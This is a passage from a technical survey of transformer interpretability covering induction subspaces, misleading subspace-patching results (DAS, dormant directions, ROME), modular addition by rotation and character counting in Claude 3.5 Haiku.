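Wang also looks for directions that many modules share. For each direction of the stream, the method sums the squared scores of all head matrices, the embedding and the unembedding, and it takes the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals. It then keeps the two with the highest ratio of positional to token information. Wang calls the plane they span an induction-critical subspace and deletes it from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

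In GPT-2 models, the positional information comes from the matrix of position vectors, which is part of the weights. Pythia models have no such matrix, so Wang estimates the positional information from activations on random tokens. The plane for Pythia therefore doesn't come from the weights alone. In Pythia-160m, the pair of directions selected with this estimate removed 95.8% of the copying advantage, while the two directions with the highest totals, chosen without regard to position, removed only 46%.

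The table compares this plane with two alternatives. One comes from principal component analysis (PCA) of activations, which finds the directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text. The other contains the two main directions of the positional matrix. Each cell gives the share of the copying advantage removed and the increase in loss (in nats) on ordinary text.

| Model | Wang's plane | Activation PCA | Positional PCA |
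|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 31.3%, +0.4 |
| GPT-2-medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 2.3%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2-large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | 2.0%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 32.1%, +4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 87.9%, +6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 68.1%, +9.3 |

Deleting a random plane removed at most 3% of the advantage in these models, so the chosen directions are important. But even a 1.3-nat increase in loss cuts the probability the model gives to the correct next token to about a quarter of its former value, on a geometric average. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so an increase of 8 or 9 nats destroys most of a Pythia model's ability to predict text. In these models, the deletion stops copying along with almost everything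 else.

The case is better for the GPT-2 models, where Wang's plane reduces ordinary performance much less than activation PCA does, though activation PCA removes slightly more copying in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large. Wang also notes that the loss on the first block of random tokens hardly changes in GPT-2 small. This is weak evidence of a selective effect, because even an intact model can't predict random tokens.

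Another weakness of the deletion is that it sets the two components to zero, whereas the experiment on groups of heads kept the average output. Replacing the two components with their averages would show how much of the damage comes from zeroing itself. Without that test, the results support the claim that copying depends on these directions, but not that they are used mainly for copying.

### Channels that weights permit and channels that inputs use

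Like the virtual weights, the composition score doesn't depend on what the stream contains. A high score means the reader would respond strongly if the writer wrote along the matching directions, but the writer may rarely do so. A channel with small singular values can also carry an important signal if the relevant components of the stream are large.

Head 8.3 in GPT-2 small illustrates the first possibility. When Merullo and colleagues searched all earlier heads for parts that connect to the queries of name-mover 9.9, part 8.3.0 scored highest, above every inhibition head. Yet deleting it changed the inhibition measure on IOI sentences by less than 0.01. The head seems to do something else. It attends far more to an earlier "pork" after "I am eating" than after "I am drinking". Across 84 pairs of this kind, its attention averaged about 35% for likely objects and 5% for unlikely ones. Adding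 a multiple of the part's writing direction to the stream raised head 9.9's attention to the tokens that head 8.3 attends to, but only from 9% to 12% on average, and inconsistently. Searching the weights was a good way to find where to look, but what it found had nothing to do with IOI.

Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction. In Wang's map, previous-token head 4.11 has the highest key-composition score of all writers into each induction head, as the standard account of induction suggests. Ablating it alone removes only 1.9% of the copying advantage, which makes the channel seem almost unused. Ablating the group's other 24 non-induction heads removes 13.5%, but ablating them together with head 4.11 removes 72.9%. The output of head 4.11 evidently matters a great deal once the alternatives are gone, and this connection is visible in the weights even though it seems negligible when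 heads are ablated one at a time.

A channel that a model uses is still only one part of a mechanism. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the induction circuit into five computations. A high composition score is relevant to only one of them, the one in which the later head reads from the right subspaces. The score doesn't show that the earlier head attends to the previous token, or that the later head's QK map matches identical tokens rather than, for example, tokens that often occur together.

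The parts of a head that matter can also change with the input. Franco and Crovella found that heads such as 8.6 use one consistent set of parts when they attend strongly to a token and a completely different set when they don't. A ranking based on weights gives each part the same rank for every input, so it can't show this change.

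## When does an intervention on a subspace mislead?

*Talking Heads* changed the outputs of inhibition heads along a line in the residual stream and recorded how a later head responded, to show that the inhibition heads signal along that line. Such experiments change an activation vector only within one subspace, and they can give the expected result even when the model never uses that subspace for the proposed purpose.

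### Patching along a direction

Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the activations of the same part of a model on inputs A and B, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1. Patching from A into B along $v$ replaces $u_B$ with

$$u_B + (v^\top u_A - v^\top u_B)\, v .$$

The result has the same projection onto $v$ as $u_A$ and agrees with $u_B$ in every direction perpendicular to $v$. For a larger subspace, one adds such a term for each vector in an orthonormal basis of the subspace. If the subspace is the whole space, this is ordinary activation patching.

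Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds $v$ by gradient descent. The researcher starts with a simple causal model of the task. For the IOI task, it might have one variable for whether the repeated name comes first or second, and a step that outputs the other name. This causal model determines which answer $c$ the network should give on input $x$ if the variable had the value from another input. With the network's weights frozen, DAS adjusts $v$ to minimise

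$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\left(c_k \mid x_k, \hat u_k\right),$$

where $\hat u_k$ is the patched activation in example $k$. The general version learns an invertible matrix that changes the coordinates of the activation, then swaps a block of the new coordinates. (Replacing the matrix with an unrestricted non-linear map would allow almost any network to match almost any causal model.) The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patches on new examples after which the network gives the answer $c$.

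The objective rewards any $v$ that produces the right answer. It contains no term for whether the network itself uses $v$.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

A patch along $v$ can change the output only if the two inputs differ along $v$ and later modules respond to changes along $v$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. The inputs differ along the first, called the disconnected direction, but it has no effect on the output. Changing the activation along the second, called the dormant direction, would affect the output, but that activation is nearly the same on all the inputs in question.

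Two dimensions are enough for an example. Suppose that later modules read only the second coordinate, and that the activations on the two inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The first coordinate is then disconnected and the second is dormant. Take $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and patch the first activation into the second. The projections are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\, v = (1,1)$ and gives

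$$(-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The patch has moved the second coordinate from 0 to 1, although that coordinate was 0 on both inputs. Patching along either axis alone would leave it at 0. For a $v$ at angle $\theta$ to the first axis, the second coordinate changes by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search that rewards effects on the output will therefore favour an equal mixture of the two directions.

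The hidden activations of an MLP layer allow many such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, the layer's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on what the layer writes. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the perpendicular ones, at most 768, form its row space.

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating modules, even if the layer plays no part in the task. The layer receives the signal from the stream, so its activations will usually differ between the inputs, including along the null space of its output matrix. That matrix can usually write in any direction of the stream, so some combination of neurons would reproduce the signal if it became active. Neither condition requires special structure in the trained weights.

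### A misleading direction and a genuine one

In GPT-2 small, the inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal that steers the name-movers in layers 9 and 10 away from one of the name positions. The layer-8 MLP lies between them but contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS at the last token, once on this MLP's hidden activations and once on the residual stream after layer 8. They also computed the residual-stream direction that most strongly shifts the name-movers' attention from one name to the other. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch makes the model predict the repeated name.

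They report the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), the share of the correct name's lead that the patch removes. At 100% the lead is gone, and above 100% the wrong name leads on average. The table gives the FLDD followed by the interchange accuracy. For the MLP direction, the "read part" is its projection onto the row space of the output matrix. Every direction of the stream is visible to some later module, so for the other two directions they projected onto the 192 dimensions that the three name-movers' queries can read.

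| Direction | Along $v$ | Read part only | Unread part only | Entire activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8, from DAS | 46.7%, 4.2% | 13.5%, 0.2% | 0%, 0% | −8%, 0% |
| Stream, from DAS | 140.7%, 74.8% | 127.5%, 63.1% | 13.9%, 0.4% | 123.6%, 54.8% |
| Stream, from name-mover attention | 111.5%, 45.1% | 106.5%, 40.6% | 2.2%, 0% | 123.6%, 54.8% |

Patching along the MLP direction removes almost half of the lead, while patching the whole layer slightly increases it. Removing the unread part of the direction eliminates most of this reduction, even though patching the unread part alone has no effect. The read and unread parts have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture in the two-dimensional example. The two word orders differ much more along the unread part.

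The DAS direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect when its unread part is removed. Its cosine similarity with the direction that the name-movers' attention depends on is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors, and the inhibition heads write along the DAS direction. So DAS can also find a direction that the model uses. Searching the residual stream is safer than searching an MLP layer because everything the model has computed at that position passes through the stream, while the real signal can bypass an MLP layer.

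### Factual recall and model editing

Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They patched hidden MLP activations from a prompt about the Colosseum into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", to make the model answer "Rome". DAS found single directions that changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they patched only the part of each direction that the MLP's output weights read, and patching the entire MLP activation hardly changed the answer.

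These patches closely resemble ROME, a method for editing facts that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. ROME changes an MLP layer's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^\top$. On an activation $u$, the edited layer writes an extra $(b^\top u)\,a$, so $b$ detects the subject and $a$ pushes the model towards the new answer. Replacing $u$ with $u - (v^\top u)\,v$, where $v$ may have any length, changes the layer's output by $-(v^\top u)\,Wv$. Editing the matrix to $W - (Wv)v^\top$ would produce the same change.

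To imitate a ROME edit, one chooses the read part of $v$ so that $Wv$ points along $a$. The unread part doesn't affect $Wv$, so one can freely choose it to make $-v^\top u$ track $b^\top u$. The size of the change to the output then depends mostly on the unread part, while its direction depends on the read part. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this imitation came close to ROME on every measure that Makelov and colleagues used. One of these was the rewrite score, which is 1 when the model gives the new answer with certainty and 0 when the edit has no effect. Without the unread part of $v$, all rewrite scores fell below 0.001.

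The comparison helps explain a puzzling result from Hase and colleagues in 2023, who found that ROME can edit a fact in layers where localisation experiments suggest the model doesn't store it. If an edit can work by activating a dormant direction, it needs only a layer that can detect the subject and write towards the new answer, and most middle layers probably can. That may be enough for someone whose goal is to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer held the original fact.

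### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reproduced the IOI results, with interchange accuracies of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, but they regard the supposed illusions as facts about how networks distribute information over many units. Natural activations vary along the null spaces of later matrices, so a good description of a representation may include directions that those matrices do not read.

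Wu and colleagues base their main technical argument on a toy network from the original paper. The network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The third unit carries the signal. Its direction, $(0,0,1)$, splits into a read part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and an unread part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Wu and colleagues put the read part into the patching formula and found that only 20% of the effect remained. The test would therefore reject a direction that both sides consider genuine.

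This counterexample fails if you rescale the read part to length 1, as the formula requires. The vector becomes $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$. If the inputs differ by $\delta$, their projections onto this vector differ by $\delta/\sqrt5$. A unit step along the vector changes the output by $\sqrt5$, so the patch changes the output by the full $\delta$. Rescaling therefore removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would make the problem worse.

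However, the toy network is not good evidence for the test either. Its single output reads only one line of the hidden space, so every direction with any effect has the same read part after rescaling. Even $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, passes. They acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the output matrix reads up to 768 dimensions and the MLP direction lost most of its effect.

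Wu and colleagues also interpret an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, noting that their own work with DAS routinely achieves much higher values. They say FLDD can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%, although the prediction is the same. In the IOI sentences, however, the correct name starts with a much larger lead, about 3.5 on average, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that lead reduces the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. This is a substantial shift for one module, but it rarely changes the answer, so a researcher who insisted on high interchange accuracy would have discarded the direction.

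For factual recall, the objection is that Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction on each pair of facts. This tests only a causal model that returns the answer from the other prompt, and many directions could satisfy it without generalising to other facts. The evidence from trained models was therefore incomplete in 2023. The IOI direction worked on sentences with new names and templates, but its effect was modest, while the directions for facts had strong effects on the pairs used to find them.

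Researchers still disagree about what the MLP result means. In the two-dimensional example, the input difference is also a sum of equal steps along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, whose effects on the second coordinate cancel. One could therefore say that the layer represents the variable twice, with opposite effects, and that patching separates the two. The algebra is consistent with this interpretation, but Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely because the same cancellation would have to occur in almost every MLP layer between two communicating modules. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that this kind of search can succeed without revealing anything the layer has learned.

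Intervening on the MLP direction gives some control over the model's output, but the experiments are evidence against the claim that GPT-2 small uses this direction to carry the position of the name.

### Checks on a proposed subspace

Several checks follow from these experiments.

- **Remove the unread part.** Project $v$ onto the directions that later modules read, rescale it to length 1 and patch again. Most of the effect should remain.
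- **Patch the entire activation.** If this has no effect but patching along $v$ does, the patch has probably separated contributions that normally cancel.
- **Compare the inputs along both parts.** If they differ along the unread part but hardly at all along the read part, the read part is dormant.
- **Identify the writers and readers.** Earlier modules should write along $v$, and the later modules that supposedly use the signal should respond to it.
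- **Randomise the module's weights.** If the search still finds an equally effective direction, its success is not evidence about the trained weights.
- **Test on new examples.** This guards against overfitting, but the MLP direction for IOI passed it, so it can't replace the other checks.

The inhibition channel in *Talking Heads* does well on most of them. Merullo and colleagues were aware of the problem and patched the channel between minimally different IOI sentences. This gave an FLDD of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%, compared with 111.5% and 45.1% for the direction based on name-mover attention. The best single direction in the residual stream, found with DAS, reached 140.7% and 74.8%, so the channel carries much of the position signal but probably not all of it.

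Patching the whole modules also works. When the IOI study gave the four inhibition heads an inverted position signal, the change amounted to an FLDD of about 128%. Patching the channel has about three-quarters of that effect, although the two studies used different prompts. The effect of patching whole modules is the clearest contrast with the MLP direction, because patching the whole MLP layer had no such effect.

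Merullo and colleagues also chose the channel by its composition scores instead of searching for whatever changed the output most, so they were less likely to assemble an effective mixture by accident. But a direction that a name-mover reads can still have a large component that the name-mover doesn't read. The most direct check would be to keep only the part of each direction that the name-mover's queries can read, rescale it and patch again.

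Deleting these directions from the weights weakened inhibition, but that result can't replace that check, because deleting a direction can also change a dormant coordinate. In the two-dimensional example, setting the projection onto $v$ to zero turns $(-1,0)$ into $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which changes the dormant coordinate from 0 to 0.5.

Wu and colleagues provide independent evidence that several heads share the signal. DAS reached an accuracy of 48% on the combined attention output of layer 8, but 0% on each head alone. The layer's two inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, mattered most, but DAS on the two together stayed below 20%. These results make an accuracy of 35% for a few narrow directions plausible.

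### Activations outside their normal range

The patched activation $(0,1)$ in the two-dimensional example is unlike either of the activations it was made from. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that the problem is more general. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, $1.41\,r$ from its centre. They proved that some such combination falls outside the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinates. In experiments, DAS and patches that add the average difference between two classes both produced activations measurably different from natural ones.

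The deviation is harmless to most claims if later modules ignore it. But it can also activate a hidden pathway, a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which two units detect class A and a third is inactive on all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input changes the decision to A, but only by activating the third unit, so the expected answer is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

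*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, checks how far a patched activation lies from normal ones. If the distance exceeds a set threshold, it labels the activation pernicious when the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect, and harmless otherwise. This rule can't distinguish misleading patches from those that work through the normal mechanism while also deviating in some irrelevant direction.

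Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such measures by building hidden pathways into four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B, and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit activates only when its input exceeds the largest value that input reaches on any test prompt. The pathways therefore don't affect normal behaviour, and switching them off shows which patches depended on them. The patches acted on the residual stream, in tasks such as choosing between "he" and "she" after a sentence about a king.

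When DAS could use pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, those pathways produced most of the effect in 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task. The share was lower for subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is stronger, ranging from 0.2–7% in GPT-2 small to 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Tests on new prompt pairs showed strong effects that generalise, which the 2023 experiments lacked. However, Liu and Chen planted the pathways and chose their strength, so the percentages don't show how often trained models contain similar pathways.

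On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at identifying successful interventions that depended on a planted pathway. These interventions often produced activations closer to normal than genuine successes did, perhaps because a small change is enough when a shortcut is available.

Liu and Chen's own test limits each MLP neuron after the patch to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the pathways that pushed neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on a fourth kind of pathway, which kept every neuron within its normal range and made only their combination unusual. Comparing combinations of neurons with nearby natural ones helped in some cases, but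 not reliably.

Penalizing unusual later activations can also make DAS less likely to mislead. In GPT-2 small, the penalty reduced the share of successful pronoun interventions that relied mainly on out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search had to avoid the directions carrying the genuine signal, the remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted pathways.

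In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception, in Qwen2.5-7B, was a form of DAS restricted to avoid the usual DAS direction and the main direction of variation. In 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement, out-of-range activity supplied more than the model's typical lead. Liu and Chen treat these as possible cases of a wrong mechanism, because the unmodified models have no planted pathway to confirm the diagnosis and limiting the neurons may change how later layers behave.

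The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about interventions that succeed by pushing neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94% of these, but at most 2.6% of those that relied on unusual combinations. Because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, their results also don't test the prediction that misleading directions are common inside MLP layers.

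## What does a module compute between its read and its write?

An intervention can show that a model uses a subspace without showing what a module does with the values it reads there. Elhage and colleagues describe the basic action of attention heads as moving information. A head applies the same OV map at every position, so what it copies is separate from which positions it takes information from.

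With fixed attention weights, a head is a linear function of the streams it reads. If two properties are present in those streams, their combined effect on the head's output is the sum of the effects each would have alone, so the head can't write something only when both are present.

Apart from normalisation, a transformer has two ways around this limit. First, the attention weights depend on the stream, so a head multiplies what it reads through its QK map by what it reads through its OV map. Second, MLP neurons apply a non-linear function to what they read. The induction and IOI circuits rely mainly on attention, and Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their 2021 study because they had had much less success understanding them.

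### Neurons as key-value pairs

In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed viewing each MLP neuron as a key-value pair. The key is the neuron's read vector $r_m$, and the value is its write vector $w_m$. With a bias $b_m$ for each neuron, the layer adds

$$\sum_m g(r_m^\top x + b_m)\, w_m$$

to the stream, so each value enters the sum in proportion to how well the stream matches its key. An attention head also adds up values according to how well their keys match. But it computes its keys and values from the text, and its weights sum to one. An MLP layer's keys and values are fixed after training, and any number of its neurons can be active at once.

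For example, suppose a stream has four dimensions. An earlier head has set the first entry to 1 if the previous token is "New", the second entry is 1 if the current token is "York", and the third raises the logit of "City". A neuron has the key $(1,1,0,0)$, a bias of $-1$ and the value $(0,0,2,0)$, and $g$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. On "New York", the neuron computes $1+1-1=1$ and writes $(0,0,2,0)$. On "New Jersey" or "old York", it computes $1-1=0$ and writes nothing. A head with fixed attention can't detect this combination of tokens.

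This description of a neuron works well when its key matches a recognisable pattern and its value has a recognisable effect. It is less helpful when many neurons contribute to one arithmetic result and none of them stores an answer, as in the following case.

### Modular addition by rotation

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number, the modulus. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does this with a modulus of 113. The input is two numbers $a$ and $b$ followed by an equals sign, where the model must output the answer. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, a 128-dimensional stream and no normalisation. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted all the training pairs, but reached nearly 100% accuracy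 on the other pairs only after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

The trained model uses a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, and proceeds as follows.

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. Each number thus becomes a point on a circle, with one circle per frequency.
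2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, they use the identities
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta,$$
which give the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute
$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$
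This step is linear, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants in the weights.
4. The model adds the results for all frequencies to obtain the logit of $c$. The sum is largest when $c$ is the remainder of $a+b$.

For example, to add 8 and 6 on a clock with 12 marks, the procedure turns them into angles of 240 and 180 degrees, whose cosines are $-0.5$ and $-1$ and whose sines are $-0.87$ and $0$. The first identity gives $(-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$ and the second gives $(-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87$. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. In the last step, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, directly opposite 2, scores $-1$.

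With 113 marks, a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one, which scores 1. For $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. For $k=35$, the same answer scores $-0.990$, so adding the two scores separates it clearly from the right answer. The model uses five frequencies, $k=14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

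### Where the products come from

The second step requires multiplication, and two of the heads do some of it through their attention patterns. At the equals sign, a head divides nearly all its attention between $a$ and $b$. Its weight on $a$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \gamma(p_a - p_b)$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and $p_a$ is a wave in $a$ with a single frequency. If $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the vectors that the OV map produces for the two numbers, the head writes

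$$\left(\tfrac12 + \gamma(p_a - p_b)\right) v_a + \left(\tfrac12 - \gamma(p_a - p_b)\right) v_b = \tfrac12(v_a + v_b) + \gamma(p_a - p_b)(v_a - v_b).$$

The last term contains $p_a v_b$ and $p_b v_a$, the kind of product that the identities need. The formula for the weights explains 98 to 99% of the variation in each head's attention. Although the softmax is not linear in general, a straight line fits it well here, and replacing it with that line slightly improves the model.

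Two heads multiply sines and cosines at $k=35$ and $k=52$. The other two heads have nearly identical OV maps and opposite attention patterns, so their products cancel and together they only strengthen the sines and cosines from the embedding. The products for the remaining three frequencies must therefore come from the MLP layer. A neuron that squared $\cos(w_k a) + \cos(w_k b)$ would produce the term $2\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$. The MLP's neurons use ReLU instead, which also produces such terms because it bends at zero.

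Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with sines and cosines of a single frequency and products of two of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the fit explained over 85% of the variance. These neurons form five groups, one for each frequency, and each group affects the logits only through sines and cosines of its own frequency.

### Evidence for the rotation account

The matrix that maps neuron activations to logits is almost exactly a sum of ten rank-one parts, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each of five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each part reads one direction of the neuron activations. If the account is right, the ten readings should be multiples of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, and these functions explain 93 to 98% of the readings' variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explains 95% of the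 variance of the logits.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
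| Keep only $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ in each neuron | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The ten directions are necessary and sufficient for the task. The improvements in the middle rows are tiny in absolute terms, but they suggest that the parts outside the account only add noise. This evidence is much stronger than the support for the textbook account of induction, because it covers what the modules compute as well as how they connect. However, this model performs only one task, so no other computation shares its neurons.

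Four more models, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies varied between models. Other training settings can produce other algorithms, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

Two studies from 2026 extend the result. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model that adds numbers shown as images. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines modular multiplication, where earlier studies had found that models use all frequencies instead of a few. It attributes this finding to the choice of coordinates. If the modulus is a prime $p$, every number from 1 to $p-1$ is a power of a fixed number $g$ modulo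 $p$, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. With $p=7$ and $g=3$, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which leaves a remainder of 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies in the same weights and shows that the model multiplies by adding exponents on a circle.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Similar geometry appears in Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. The input contains no character counts, so the model has to compute the current line's length, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. In one example, the line has 42 characters, the limit is about 50, and "aluminum" with its space and full stop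 needs ten more, so the correct prediction is a line break.

To find out how the model represents the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe for the count reached an $R^2$ of 0.985 (where 1 is a perfect prediction), so someone who used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

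The curve is a compromise between storing the 150 counts along a single direction and giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would take 150 dimensions. It keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts distinguishable. With a single direction, either the vectors for high counts would have to be extremely long or neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. Normalisation makes this worse because it removes differences in length.

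The first layers build the curve from the lengths of the tokens. Several counting heads attend to the last line break early in a line and spread their attention over recent tokens later. The share of a head's attention on the line break indicates how many tokens have passed. The head's OV map converts this token count into a character count at about four characters per token, with a correction for longer or shorter tokens. Each first-layer head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the outputs grow and shrink at different counts, so their sum is curved. Five of these heads predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

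### Comparing the count with the line width

The model also represents the line width on a curve at the line-break tokens. Some heads in later layers, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with this width. Their QK maps rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

A circle gives a simplified picture of this step. Suppose that each character corresponds to an angle $\theta$, so that count $i$ is at $(\cos\theta i, \sin\theta i)$ and width $k$ at $(\cos\theta k, \sin\theta k)$. If the QK map rotates the count by $\theta\varepsilon$, the attention score is proportional to

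$$\cos\big(\theta(i + \varepsilon - k)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The formula has the same form as $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ in modular addition. If the count and the width were single numbers, the score would be proportional to their product. It would simply rise with the count and would have no peak near the end of the line.

One such head is not enough to determine the distance to the limit, because its output can be similar at different distances. For example, one head's output is almost the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The model therefore has several boundary heads with different values of $\varepsilon$. Each head's output lies almost along a line, and the sum of these outputs forms a curve in a plane that distinguishes all the distances in the relevant range. The plane captures 92% of the variance between these distances.

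Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the likely next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. If each were a single coordinate, a neuron with the read vector $(-1, 1)$ would compute the word's length minus the space left, and ReLU would make its output zero whenever the word fits. For "aluminum", the result is $10 - 8 = 2$. The model represents each quantity along a curve instead, but the curves bend only moderately here, so a flat boundary still works well for separating words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary in three dimensions and tested it on real text, where it scored 0.91 on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

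### Interventions on the line-breaking circuit

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count subspace by setting it to zero in one early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break, so the model seems to use the subspace mainly for this task. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example. If $\mu_i$ is the average activation for count $i$, they replaced the activation $x$ with

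$$x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

in three adjacent early layers, and made a matching change at the token before. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the count subspace. Replacing the number of remaining characters in its two-dimensional subspace had the same kind of effect.

These experiments avoid a major weakness of searches such as DAS, which can pick up a dormant direction by accident because they look for directions with a large effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues took the subspaces from averages, so they were unlikely to make this mistake. The replacement values also correspond to real counts, which should keep the activations close to their normal range.

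The researchers also used the circuit to find inputs that mislead the model. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 without the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

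Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. They also expect the final decision to be more complicated than a flat boundary, because many words consist of several tokens.

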